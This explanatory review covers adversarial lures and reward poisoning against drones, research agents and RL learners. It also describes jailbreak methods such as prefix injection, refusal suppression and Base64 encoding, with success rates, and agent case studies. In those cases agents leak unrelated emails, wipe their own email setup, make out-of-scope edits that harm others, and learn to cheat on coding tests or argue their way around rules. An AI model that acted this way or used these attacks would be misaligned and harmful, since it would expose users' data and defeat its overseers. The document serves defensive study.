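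One of the drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, could already measure distance. According to DJI, it has paired cameras covering all directions and can measure distances of 0.5 to 18 metres ahead. The umbrella still drew it from 12 metres to within 9 in six flights out of ten. It is unclear from the specifications whether the drone's tracking uses these measurements, but the sensor evidently doesn't protect the drone unless the drone uses it to check the cue that the attacker is forging.

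The Mini 4 Pro may have avoided crashing because of its sensors or because it started six times farther away. DJI lists only downward-facing sensing for the Neo, and DroneXL reports that the HoverAir X1 has no obstacle-avoidance sensors. Comparing the Neo with its successor might be fairer, since DJI has given the Neo 2 a forward-facing laser rangefinder for detecting obstacles. If the Neo and Neo 2 both faced the same umbrella from 2 metres, the starting distance could not explain a difference in crashes.

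An attacker may also be able to forge the second measurement. A known attack that falsifies a drone's depth readings by projecting light at its paired cameras has a range of 6 metres, which is why Xie and colleagues included that distance among their thresholds. A lure could bring a drone close enough for the attack to work.

Whether a fix would be welcome depends on who is flying the drone, since it would protect stalkers' drones as well as police ones. Police in the United States use tracking drones to follow people, and a suspect with an umbrella could bring one down. But stalkers use them too, and Xie and colleagues point out that their "attacker" may be a victim defending themselves, who could capture the drone and use its flight logs to identify the pilot. Bell (2026), in *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones*, reports that the team told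 DJI and HoverAir about the weakness.

### False trails in a library

Software agents search for a target by following links and opening files, and an attacker can plant false signs of where it is. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* tested this with agents that reviewed scientific literature. A typical task was to find the most influential papers on Adam, a widely used algorithm for training neural networks. The agents could search for papers, open them and list their references, using at most ten tool calls.

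The researchers started with a real citation network of 9,878 papers and added fake ones. The fake papers' references led to more fakes and eventually back to the start. The most convincing fakes appeared to come from leading conferences and journals. This agent uses prestige and citation counts as cues, much as the drone uses the size of the box.

About 5,300 of the study's roughly 11,000 runs tested these traps, and the rest tested false claims in search results. The main measure was the entry rate, the share of runs in which the agent opened at least one fake paper. It was 96.1% for Qwen2.5-72B, 94.6% for GPT-4o, 74.7% for DeepSeek-V3 and 25.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama-3-70B's rate was 5.6%, mainly because it hardly used its tools. It opened a paper and followed references in 8 of 450 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of those.

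These rates are less alarming than they sound because opening a fake paper does little harm. A careful human researcher might have to open one to discover that it was fake. Runs without any fakes had an entry rate of zero, but only because there were no fakes to open. A more useful control would put genuine papers in the same positions, to show how often agents open whatever their search returns. Agents entered 55.4% of traps with convincing fakes and 26.4% of those with obvious anomalies, which is some evidence that the false signs mattered.

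Agents rarely looped, although the paper describes its traps as causing infinite loops. In a breakdown of 2,308 runs, agents revisited fake papers repeatedly in only 0.9%. They went back only once in 30.6%, read fakes without going back in 27.0%, and never entered a trap in 41.5%. Apart from Llama-3, agents that entered a trap spent between 44% and 73% of their paper visits on fakes, an average of about two fake papers out of four visited.

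The more serious damage was in the finished reviews. Both GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 recommended a survey of Adam that did not exist, and Qwen2.5 added that it had 450 citations, which gives readers a reason to trust a false source. The agents caused this harm by trying to do their task. The entry rate doesn't measure it, because an agent that opens five fakes and discards them scores as badly as one that opens a single fake and recommends it.

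The researchers repeated the test on five newer models, available by February 2026. On average, the models entered 72.7% of the traps, with GPT-5.2 at 51.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 58.0% and Qwen3.5 at 99.0%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made just under a fifth of their paper visits to fakes, compared with more than two-fifths for GPT-4o.

Scepticism about a source's claims did not reliably keep an agent out of the traps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted false claims in search results better than the other newer models, yet it entered more than half of the traps. The researchers also tried to predict from the features of a run whether an attack would succeed, but a predictor trained on one kind of attack did little better than chance on the other.

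Two simple defences each cut the traps' success rate from 48.5% to zero. One filtered out text that a language model scored as statistically unusual, and the other was a prompt telling the agent to scrutinise its tools' results. But agents also began to reject genuine results, and the share of ordinary tasks they completed fell from 83% to 48% with the filter and 54% with the prompt.

### Decoy routes for security agents

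*AgentLSD* better measures how much a false trail hinders an agent, because it includes the same task with and without one. In each challenge, an agent must break into a deliberately flawed web application and retrieve a secret string called a flag. One trap adds a note to the page that points to a decoy administrators' login. Another shows a false example of what a flag looks like.

The decoy login is a lure by the definitions used here, although the paper classes it as "goal hijack". An agent tries the login because it is still trying to find the flag, and an administrators' area looks like a way to reach it.

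Six models attempted 11 challenges without traps and captured 41% of the flags. The researchers then ran 3,061 trials with 14 traps on the four strongest models. GPT-5 faced only the five most damaging traps because of its cost. The researchers report results for the five challenges that models solved most often, since a trap can't lower a success rate that is already near zero.

The traps most consistently made agents work longer. A normal solution took 10 to 30 turns, and agents that still found the flag typically needed about 20 more turns and 2,000 more tokens of reasoning. One fake error page added 39 turns to a challenge that Gemma-4 31B usually solved in about 10, though Gemma still solved it every time. The effect on success varied much more between models. Traps that pointed the agent somewhere else cut GPT-OSS 120B's solutions by roughly half to two-thirds, while Gemma lost almost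 none.

Logs of visits to the decoys help to explain the difference.

| Model | Runs in which it visited a decoy | Solved after visiting | Solved without visiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% |

DeepSeek-V4 visited decoys most often, but its performance didn't suffer. GPT-OSS spent a median of about 14 steps on them, compared with about 4 for the other two models. The researchers conclude that robustness depends more on leaving a decoy than on avoiding it. This seems right, but the table alone can't prove it, because an agent that is already stuck has more reason to try a decoy, so some of the failures may have caused the visits. The researchers also ran each combination only five times, with no control that added harmless text and no tests of statistical significance.

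In these challenges, the agent only loses a game and runs up a larger bill. In a real break-in, an intruder gains if the agent investigating it spends its time on a decoy. *AgentLSD* also mentions a more dangerous possibility, in which an intruder could forge a log entry that marks a problem as fixed, leading the agent to close the investigation. The researchers did not test this, so their results show only wasted effort and missed flags.

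Each challenge included a check similar to the drone's second distance measurement. The agent could submit a flag to a separate service, which the attacker did not control and which rejected fakes. The service did not help an agent that was still searching the decoy routes, because it could not detect whether the agent was getting closer to a real flag. *AgentLSD* therefore suggests also limiting how long an agent pursues a lead that produces no supporting evidence, and returning it to its original goal when it reaches the limit.

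## Rewards planted to steer a learning agent

A *planted reward* is a reward, real or falsified, that an attacker attaches to the behaviour they want from a reward-seeking agent. An attacker who controls what the agent gains can make the wrong action rewarding, without having to deceive the agent about where its goal is.

A delivery robot might learn from the points it earns for each parcel. A thief who wants it to leave parcels at an unguarded back door could break into the system that records the points and add some for every parcel left there. Researchers call this attack *reward poisoning*. The added points are false because the owner never meant to give them.

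Alternatively, the thief could block the corridor to the front desk, making the back door the quickest place to deliver. The scoring system would still work as the owner designed it, and the robot would really earn its points. If the robot's objective were instead to increase an account's balance, the thief could pay into the account for each parcel. This could work even if the robot knew exactly who was paying and why.

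Securing the scoring system would stop the false points but would not clear the corridor or prevent the payments. All these methods exploit the robot's objective, because each works only while the robot is trying to earn more.

### How large the bait must be

Suppose the robot is at a junction. It can deliver its parcel to the front desk now for 5 points, or to the back door four steps later, where it normally earns nothing. Either delivery ends the run, and the robot's discount factor is 0.9.

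A bait of b points at the back door is worth b × 0.9⁴ at the junction, or about 0.656b. The robot prefers it when

$$b > \frac{5}{0.9^4} \approx 7.62$$

The bait must therefore be worth more than 7.62 points to work, or more than 14.3 if it is ten steps away and 41.1 if it is twenty. A robot that discounts future rewards less can be drawn by a smaller bait at the same distance. With a discount factor of 0.99, 5.21 points four steps away would be enough.

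The bait must also be larger if the safe option keeps giving rewards. If the robot could earn 5 points at the front desk on every step, indefinitely, that would be worth 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 50 points. A single bait that ended the run would then have to exceed 76.2 points.

In the original example, the thief could instead cut the front desk's reward to just below zero, a change of 5 points rather than 7.62. They could also split the change, taking a little over 3.02 points from the front desk and adding the same amount at the back door. Cutting the front desk's reward makes the smallest total change, while splitting keeps each alteration smaller. A thief who wanted to avoid notice would have to guess whether the owner was more likely to spot one larger change or two smaller ones.

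### Making a chosen policy the best one

Real agents face many choices, and changing the reward for one can affect the value of others. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) worked out how to steer an agent's whole policy. Their agent maximises its undiscounted average reward per step. The attacker knows how the environment works but doesn't need to know the agent's learning algorithm.

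The attacker begins by choosing a *target policy*, π†, which specifies the action they want in every state. They then alter the rewards so that this policy beats every alternative by a margin ε:

$$\rho(\pi^\dagger) \ge \rho(\pi) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every other policy } \pi$$

Here ρ is a policy's average reward per step in the altered environment. The margin matters because an agent learning from experience may spend a long time on a policy that is nearly as good as the best one. With a wider margin, the agent loses more reward each time it departs from the target policy, so it departs less often.

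Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker only needs to check the target policy's *neighbours*, which differ from it in a single state. With 100 states and two actions in each, that means checking 100 policies instead of about 10³⁰.

The attacker now looks for the smallest change that meets the condition:

$$\min_{R} \; \lVert R - \bar{R} \rVert_p$$

R̄ is the original set of rewards and R is the altered set. The number p determines how the attacker combines the individual changes into one measure. With p = 1, this measure is the total change, and as p goes to infinity, it becomes the largest single change. When the attacker alters rewards, this problem always has a solution, and a computer can find it efficiently.

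The cost depends mainly on how attractive each departure from the target policy was to begin with. For a departure that takes action a in state s, Rakhsha and colleagues define

$$\chi(s,a) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\rho(\text{neighbour}) - \rho(\pi^\dagger) + \varepsilon}{\mu(s)}\right)$$

The averages are those before the attack, and μ(s) is the share of time the departing agent spends in state s. Suppose a departure earns 0.2 points more per step than the target policy, and the attacker wants the target policy to lead by a margin of 0.1. The attacker must then lower the departure's average by 0.3. If the departing agent spends 30% of its time in that state, this takes a cut of 1 point in the reward for the departure. If it spends only 3% of its time there, the cut has to be 10 points.

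These quantities give an upper and a lower bound on the cost of the best attack:

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\max \chi \;\le\; \text{cost} \;\le\; \lVert \chi \rVert_p$$

The upper bound is the size of the change made by cutting the reward for each departure by its own χ and leaving everything else alone. The lower bound depends on the most attractive departure and on α, which measures how much the agent's possible next states overlap between any two choices of state and action. If two choices lead to entirely different states, α is zero and the lower bound is useless. In the four-state world the researchers used for their simulations, α is 0.1. If the size of the change is measured by the largest change to any single reward, the upper bound there is 20 times the lower one, so the theory gives only a rough idea of how much the attacker must change the rewards.

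### Why a lasting attack uses penalties

An attacker who alters the rewards before the agent plans has to do so only once. If the agent keeps learning from experience, the attacker has to falsify the reward each time the agent reaches an altered one. The more often a bait attracts the agent, the more rewards the attacker has to falsify.

For such an agent, Rakhsha and colleagues leave the rewards for the target policy unchanged and cut the rewards for everything else. The attacker then changes a reward only when the agent strays from the target policy, which happens less and less often as it learns. If the delivery robot makes a million deliveries to the back door, adding 7.62 points to the reward for each one changes rewards by a total of 7.62 million points. If it strays to the front desk 1,000 times while learning, cutting that reward by 5 points each time changes rewards by a total of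 about 5,000 points.

Rakhsha and colleagues also studied attacks that leave the rewards unchanged and alter where actions lead, as when the thief blocks the corridor. One version redirects every unwanted action towards the worst state in the environment. These attacks can fail; for example, they cannot make one policy better than another if every state gives the same reward. In the simulations, they became impossible when the margin exceeded 0.85, while changing the rewards always worked. An extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), adds discounting and shows that changing rewards and transitions together can require less tampering than changing either alone.

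### Adapting the reward to the learner

A planted reward has no effect until the learner finds it. The delivery robot has to try the back door by chance, which could take a very long time in a larger building. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker who can watch the agent learn can greatly shorten that time.

Their agent uses *Q-learning*. It keeps a table of estimates of the discounted reward each action in each state will eventually bring. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to explore. The attacker can see the table and change each reward by at most Δ.

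If Δ is small enough, the agent is safe in the long run. With a discount factor of γ, changing every reward by Δ can shift an estimate by at most Δ/(1 − γ), or 10Δ when γ is 0.9. The attacker can push the best action's estimate down and another's up, so the agent still learns the right policy if

$$\Delta < \frac{(1-\gamma) \times \text{gap}}{2}$$

The gap is the smallest difference, across all states, between the values of the best and second-best actions. With a gap of 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the agent can tolerate reward changes of up to 0.05 per step. Zhang and colleagues suggest defending agents by designing rewards that produce large gaps.

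Above a higher threshold, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually. A *non-adaptive* attack always makes the same change to the reward for a given action in a given state, then waits for the agent to try every action in every state. This wait can grow exponentially with the number of states, because the agent may need a long run of random moves to reach a distant one.

Among the states where the attacker wants the agent to take a particular action, the adaptive attack picks the one farthest from the start and rewards moves towards it. Once the agent has learned the action there, the attack moves on to the next-farthest state without undoing what the agent has already learned. In grid-like environments, the time needed then grows only polynomially with the number of states, rather than exponentially. For 50 states, 50² is 2,500, while 2⁵⁰ is about a quadrillion.

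This guarantee holds only if the attacker can make large changes to the reward and cares about the agent's behavior in only a few states, because the attack time still grows exponentially with the number of those states.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on a row of five states. The agent received a reward of -0.1 for each move and 1 for reaching the right-hand end, but the attacker wanted it to walk into the wall at the left-hand end. The agent's table did not match the attacker's policy for an average of 9,430 steps under a non-adaptive attack and 30.4 under the adaptive one. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of adapting, because each change to the reward was limited to 0.2 in the non-adaptive attack and 1 in the adaptive one. In a fairer test, both attacks had a limit of 2 and the row varied from 3 to 12 states. As the row got longer, the number of mismatched steps grew roughly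 exponentially under the best non-adaptive attack and linearly under the adaptive one. With a limit of 0.1, adapting gave no advantage.

### What happens when rewards have limits

Many reward systems have a fixed range, such as one to five stars. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed range can prevent an attacker who can only change rewards from succeeding. Following Rakhsha and colleagues, they let the attacker alter a reward only when the agent departs from the target policy.

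Their counterexample has two rooms and lasts two steps. In each room, the agent can stay or switch to the other. All rewards must lie between 0 and 1. Staying in room A earns 0.25, staying in room B earns 0.6, and switching earns 1. The attacker wants the agent to always stay where it is.

An agent that starts in room A and stays there earns 0.25 twice, or 0.5. If it switches to room B, the attacker can cut the reward for switching from 1 to 0 but no lower. The agent then stays in room B and earns 0.6, which the attacker may not change because staying is the behavior they want. Switching therefore still earns more than staying in room A. If the attacker could report a reward of −0.2 for switching, the total would fall to 0.4 and the attack would succeed.

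The restriction on which rewards the attacker may alter matters here as much as the range does. An attacker free to raise the reward for staying in room A could add a little over 0.05 to it and cut the reward for switching to 0. The agent would then stay, and every reward would remain within range. But the attacker would have to add this bonus in every episode that starts in room A, so the total change to the rewards would grow in proportion to training time. The result therefore shows that in some environments no attack of this kind can succeed with a small total change, but an attacker able to make a large enough change could still succeed in this one.

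Rangi and colleagues showed that when rewards are unbounded, an attacker can always steer the agent to a target policy by changing rewards alone, even without knowing at first the average rewards or how actions lead from one state to another. The total change required grows roughly as the square root of the number of training episodes, because a good learning algorithm's total loss from mistakes grows at about that rate and the attacker changes rewards only when the agent departs from the target policy. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, 10,000 episodes would require about 100 units of change and a million would require about 1,000, so the attacker would falsify a smaller share of the agent's experience in longer training runs.

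Limiting the range of rewards doesn't protect an agent if the attacker can also intercept its actions. When the agent chooses an action the attacker doesn't want, the attacker substitutes the one it does want and reports a reward of 0. This attack always works, and the total tampering it requires is again of order √T.

### Extortion without deception

An attacker can also steer a reward-seeking agent by making the agent's rewards depend on how it treats the attacker. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but when they play repeatedly, cooperating can earn a player more over time.

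In 2012, Press and Dyson discovered that one player can extort the other in a repeated game. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, a strategy that looks only at the previous round can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs. For an extortioner E and a victim V, with the payoffs above, the relationship is

$$\text{payoff}_E - 1 = \chi \times (\text{payoff}_V - 1)$$

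Here χ is the *extortion factor*, unrelated to the χ in the cost bounds. Whenever the victim's payoff rises by one point, the extortioner's rises by χ points.

Take an extortion factor of 3. One strategy that enforces it is to cooperate with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only the extortioner cooperated and 7/26 after only the victim did, and never after both defected. The long-run averages per round are then:

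| How often the victim cooperates | Victim's payoff | Extortioner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

The victim earns most by always cooperating, but this gets it only 1.91 instead of the 3 that fair cooperation would bring. Giving in is still its best option even if it knows the extortioner's full strategy. This meets the conditions for exploiting an objective, because the victim accepts the bad terms in pursuit of its own payoff, while a victim that cared about equal payoffs would refuse them.

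The relationship between the payoffs holds whatever the victim does, but the extortioner's high score depends on the victim adjusting its play to raise its own payoff. The victim must also treat the extortioner's strategy as fixed instead of trying to change it, and the game must last long enough for the average payoffs to settle.

A victim that refuses unfair terms can defect every round, which brings both players down to 1 point per round. The victim then earns 0.91 points less per round than under those terms, and the extortioner earns 2.73 less. If the extortioner never changes its strategy, the victim just loses points. But an extortioner that also tries to raise its own payoff has good reason to offer better terms. With an extortion factor of 1, its strategy becomes tit-for-tat, as *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes, and two players who start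 by cooperating can each earn 3. If the victim refused for 100 rounds before getting fair terms, it would recover its losses in about 83 more. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that such "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation. However, extortioners may hold firm if they also gain from beating their victims, as the title of *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* indicates.

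People don't reliably refuse to give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the game was long enough and the players knew they were facing a computer, extortionate programs scored higher than generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Players may have thought refusal was pointless because a fixed program wouldn't change its behavior in response.

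### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

These results show that someone who controls a learner's rewards can often control what it learns. However, the formulas for how much tampering an attack requires don't carry over to language models. They apply to small environments and to algorithms with proven guarantees, whereas a language model can encounter an almost unlimited range of text and trains for a limited time.

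The theory also doesn't show that someone can bribe a trained model. A promise of reward in a conversation doesn't normally change the model's weights. A model that learned from rewards may not seek them, just as the agent rewarded for following a red blob learned to follow the blob rather than to seek reward. Whether bad rewards during training can change a model's behaviour is therefore a separate question from whether a trained model will act badly to get a reward.

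There is fairly direct evidence that rewards can train a model to behave harmfully. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, with a reward that favoured answering harmful requests phrased as maths problems and penalised answering the same requests in plain form. Within 60 training steps, the share of new maths-style requests that got seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82%. The share barely rose for plain requests, so ordinary testing could easily miss the bad behaviour.

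The researchers also trained versions of the model to follow a written constitution that included a rule against causing harm, then gave them the same bad rewards. These versions gave harmful answers to 60% of the maths-style requests after 60 steps, but had almost caught up with the original model by step 120. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. This suggests the models still considered their rules but had learned to argue their way around them. In such cases it is hard to tell whether an attacker has exploited a model's objective or replaced it.

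Khursheed and colleagues also trained models in coding environments where cheating could earn reward. This is closer to blocking the corridor than to falsifying the points, because the environment's own scoring rewarded cheating. On new tasks that no one could solve honestly, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. Models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat.

An attacker may be able to steer a learning agent without controlling its reward system. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) reported in *Backdoors in RLVR* that poisoning less than 2% of the training data could implant a hidden trigger for harmful answers, without changing the program that checks answers and assigns rewards.

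Whether a trained model will pursue an offered reward depends on what it learned in training. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, trained language models on harmless money tasks in a synthetic environment that displayed the payoff. The models learned to chase the displayed payoff even at the expense of the real task. When the display offered a payoff for an unsafe action, they abandoned the safe action they otherwise always took. They went back to it when the researchers hid the display, and models that had never seen the display during training stayed honest. Hiding the display is a good matched control, and it shows that the visible payoff caused the unsafe choice.

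*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training, before any safety training. The researchers trained some copies of each version on invented documents in which the automated grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and other copies on documents in which the two preferences were reversed. They then gave the models a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to be honest.

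A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's behavior therefore depended more on its beliefs about the grader later in training, which could give an attacker more to exploit. But the researchers instilled these beliefs through further training, partly because a model might not believe such claims in a prompt.

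Neither experiment offered a finished assistant a real payment from a stranger. A direct test could ask an agent to increase an account's balance, then have another party offer to pay into that account if the agent takes a harmful action. In the control, the other party would offer the same sum for the same action, but would pay it into an account the agent had no reason to care about.

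## Requests that turn helpfulness against a model's rules

Few people can tamper with a model's rewards, but anyone can send it a request that sets its training to help against its training to refuse. Sometimes the attacker is a user who wants a forbidden answer. When an agent manages someone's email or files, the attacker may be a stranger who claims to be upset or in a hurry.

### Competing objectives

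The best-known explanation of why jailbreaks work comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*. Developers train a language model to predict text, to follow instructions and to avoid harm. Wei and colleagues called these *competing objectives*, because some requests make it impossible to satisfy all of them. One of their attacks, *prefix injection*, works like this:

1. The user asks for something harmful and adds that the answer must open with a certain friendly phrase.
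2. The instruction about the opening is harmless in itself. Training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the phrase.
3. The model chooses each word in the light of the words before it. In the text it learned from, a refusal rarely follows a cheerful agreement, so it tends to carry on and answer.

Only the second step uses the model's helpfulness. The third relies on its tendency to continue text plausibly, which it would have even without training to be helpful. Another attack, *refusal suppression*, imposes style rules that forbid the usual wording of a refusal.

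Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests based on the developers' safety tests. They labelled the answers by hand and counted any answer that addressed the harmful request as a success, even if it was inaccurate. Both attacks had a matched control.

| Version of the request | Harmful answers from GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% |
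| With a friendly opening that implies agreement | 22% |
| With a neutral greeting as the opening | 6% |
| With rules against the wording of refusals | 25% |
| With the same rules reversed | 0% |

One opening succeeded seven times and the other twice, a difference that could be chance. The difference between the rules of style, eight successes against none, is much less likely to be chance. On Claude v1.3, prefix injection never worked, while refusal suppression worked on 16% of requests and its reversed version on none.

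Wei and colleagues described another cause, *mismatched generalisation*. Safety training covers a narrower range of text than the rest of a model's training, so the model may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. They showed this by writing requests in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the encoded requests, while GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read them. These attacks don't need a conflict between helping and refusing, because the refusal training doesn't apply.

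The most successful attacks combined the two causes, so we can't tell from them which matters more. The strongest got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 94% of the 32 requests and on 93% of 317 new ones. An attacker who could pick the best of 28 methods for each request would have succeeded on all 32 with every model.

### How newer models fare

Ready-made jailbreaks now rarely work on the leading closed models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, using another model to write the persuasive and adaptive attacks. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

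| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates and encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated attempts that adapt to the replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The fixed templates included both role play and Base64, so simple versions of the attack could no longer exploit either of the 2023 weaknesses. Persuasion presents the harmful request as legitimate work, such as research on coercion or a company's study of fraud. It makes the harmful answer look helpful, whereas jailbreaks built on moral dilemmas make refusing look harmful. Persuasion therefore comes closer to exploiting the model's objective than an encoding such as Base64 does.

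Fable 5.1 resisted persuasion less well than its predecessor, Fable 5. Franco used a newer model to attack Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference.

A model can also score well by answering less often. Fable 5 returned nothing to 44% of the persuasive and adaptive attacks. Among the adaptive attacks it did answer, 9.7% succeeded, close to the 10.1% for Opus 4.8. The models do differ on persuasive attacks, which succeeded in 0.7% of answered attempts on Fable 5, 3.1% on Opus 4.8 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1.

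In a sample of Fable 5.1's harmful answers to persuasion attempts, about a fifth began like refusals or warnings. One declined to help with emotional abuse but still gave the user a list of the tactics, presented as things to recognise. The model had acted on both of its aims in turn, first following its rules and then being helpful.

OpenAI's models have improved too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from attackers trying to beat earlier models, so such comparisons probably favour the newer one. But Astra also did better against attackers that adapted over several turns and were not used in its training.

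Models that anyone can download are much easier to jailbreak. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, tested 70 known jailbreaks on 15 such models. With five tries at each request, their best method of choosing jailbreaks succeeded 97% of the time on average. Even without a jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers to about 44% of the requests.

### Social pressure on agents

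An agent with access to email and files can do harm without writing anything forbidden. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents on their own virtual machines, with email accounts, a chat server and the ability to run commands. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, but for two weeks twenty AI researchers could also talk to the agents and try to make them fail. The team wanted to show that serious failures could happen, so it reported case studies rather than failure rates.

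In one case, a researcher with no authority over an agent called Ash complained to it about lost emails. The researcher rejected every solution Ash offered and accused it of breaching privacy, and Ash apologised. The researcher then said time was running out and a full list of recent messages would be quicker to search. Ash sent details of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher. When the researcher asked for the text as well, Ash sent the contents of nine unrelated messages.

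In another case, Ash had made a real mistake by naming six researchers in a public post without their consent. When one of them objected, Ash offered to remove the name, but the researcher dismissed this and each later offer as not enough. Ash then deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files and agreed to leave the server, after which it refused to respond to other users. It would not erase its whole memory file. When its owner told it to stay on the server, it agreed at once. Shapira and colleagues blame Ash's concessions on training that makes a model helpful and responsive to distress.

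A third researcher told Ash a secret by email and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting the whole email account, checked that the researcher wanted this, and wiped its own email setup. The secret was still on the mail provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall Ash's email setup.

All three cases involve the same agent, which ran on Kimi K2.5, so they may reflect that set-up more than agents in general. The agents turned down some requests, including one to help send emails under a false identity. But none of the three researchers had to hide a command or use technical tricks to get what they wanted.

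### Favours between agents

Agents may also bypass the rules to help each other when nobody is attacking them. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave pairs of agents separate tasks in a shared codebase, where each agent could edit only its own files. One agent, the requester, needed a change to a file belonging to the other, the helper. The agents had instructions to send such requests to a reviewer, who would approve only harmless changes.

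After two tasks, the reviewer stopped responding. The helper could still edit its own file, so it could make the change for the requester without breaking any access rule, which Choudhury and colleagues call a favour. On some tasks, the obvious change would break an absent team's service, but there was always a safe alternative.

Across four models, helpers did at least one favour in 58.8% of runs. Of the favours on tasks with a hidden danger, 43.7% harmed the absent team. Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually found the safe alternative and did harm in at most 1.4% of these cases, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did harm in up to 75%. In a second benchmark, based on real open-source projects, helpers did a favour in 95% of runs.

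This is not an attack as defined here, because nobody arranged the circumstances to cause harm. An attacker could make it one by controlling the requester and asking for a change that would break someone else's service, or by making the reviewer unavailable and waiting.

The researchers then tried several remedies with GPT-6 Luna, running each 20 times. They tested the penalty and the two kinds of feedback only on tasks with a hidden danger, so these three have their own baseline.

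| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Harmful share of favours on dangerous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | 86% | 44.7% |
| Agents may send requests only to the reviewer | 61% | 44.4% |
| No shared chat channel | 20% | 33.3% |
| Agents may edit only what their own task needs | 0% | No favours |
| *Dangerous tasks only:* no extra rule | 77.5% | 43.9% |
| Penalty for harming the absent team | 70.5% | 24.1% |
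| Feedback listing the files edited before a failure | 82.5% | 25.5% |
| Feedback identifying the edit that caused it | 87% | 20.7% |

The rule about where to send requests had a limited effect because helpers could read messages to the reviewer in the shared channel and often acted on them. Restricting the helpers ended the favours altogether. Feedback about the damage was more useful because it roughly halved the share of harmful favours, while agents helped slightly more often than before. However, feedback arrives only after something has broken, so it can't prevent the first failure.

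### Refunds and meetings

Customer-service agents are an obvious target because they can grant concessions that cost their principal money. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested five models in ten service settings, using 100 scripts in which a customer asked for something against company policy. Two judge models scored the first reply. Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time in airline support, 28% at a hotel front desk and 2% in a second-hand marketplace. After adjusting for the setting and the judge, success rates by model ranged from 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. The agents had no tools, so they could go along with a request in their replies but could not issue a refund.

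Zhang suggests that customers can exploit the agents' helpful style, but the scripts don't isolate its effect, since some encode the request or tell the model to ignore its instructions. The most effective technique, with a success rate of 26.2%, broke a request into innocent-looking parts for the model to put together. It works by hiding the request, which is closer to mismatched generalisation than to an appeal for help. There were only about ten scripts per setting, so the high airline figure may also partly reflect the choice of scripts.

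Agents that deal with other people's agents face similar pressure. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents arrange meetings between a professor and students or teaching assistants. Every agent used GPT-5.4 in one version, while in the other, one agent, usually the professor's, used Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers then made some of the agents faulty.

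| Faulty behaviour | Result with GPT-5.4 only | Result with one agent on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One of three assistants keeps making excuses in a group chat | Meetings booked fell from 90% to 0% | Meetings booked fell from 90% to 30% |
| A student threatens to report the professor for discrimination | Professor gave way in 30% of runs | Professor gave way in 10% |
| An agent falsely reports that the other's existing appointment is off | Worked in 100% of runs | Worked in 20% to 30% |

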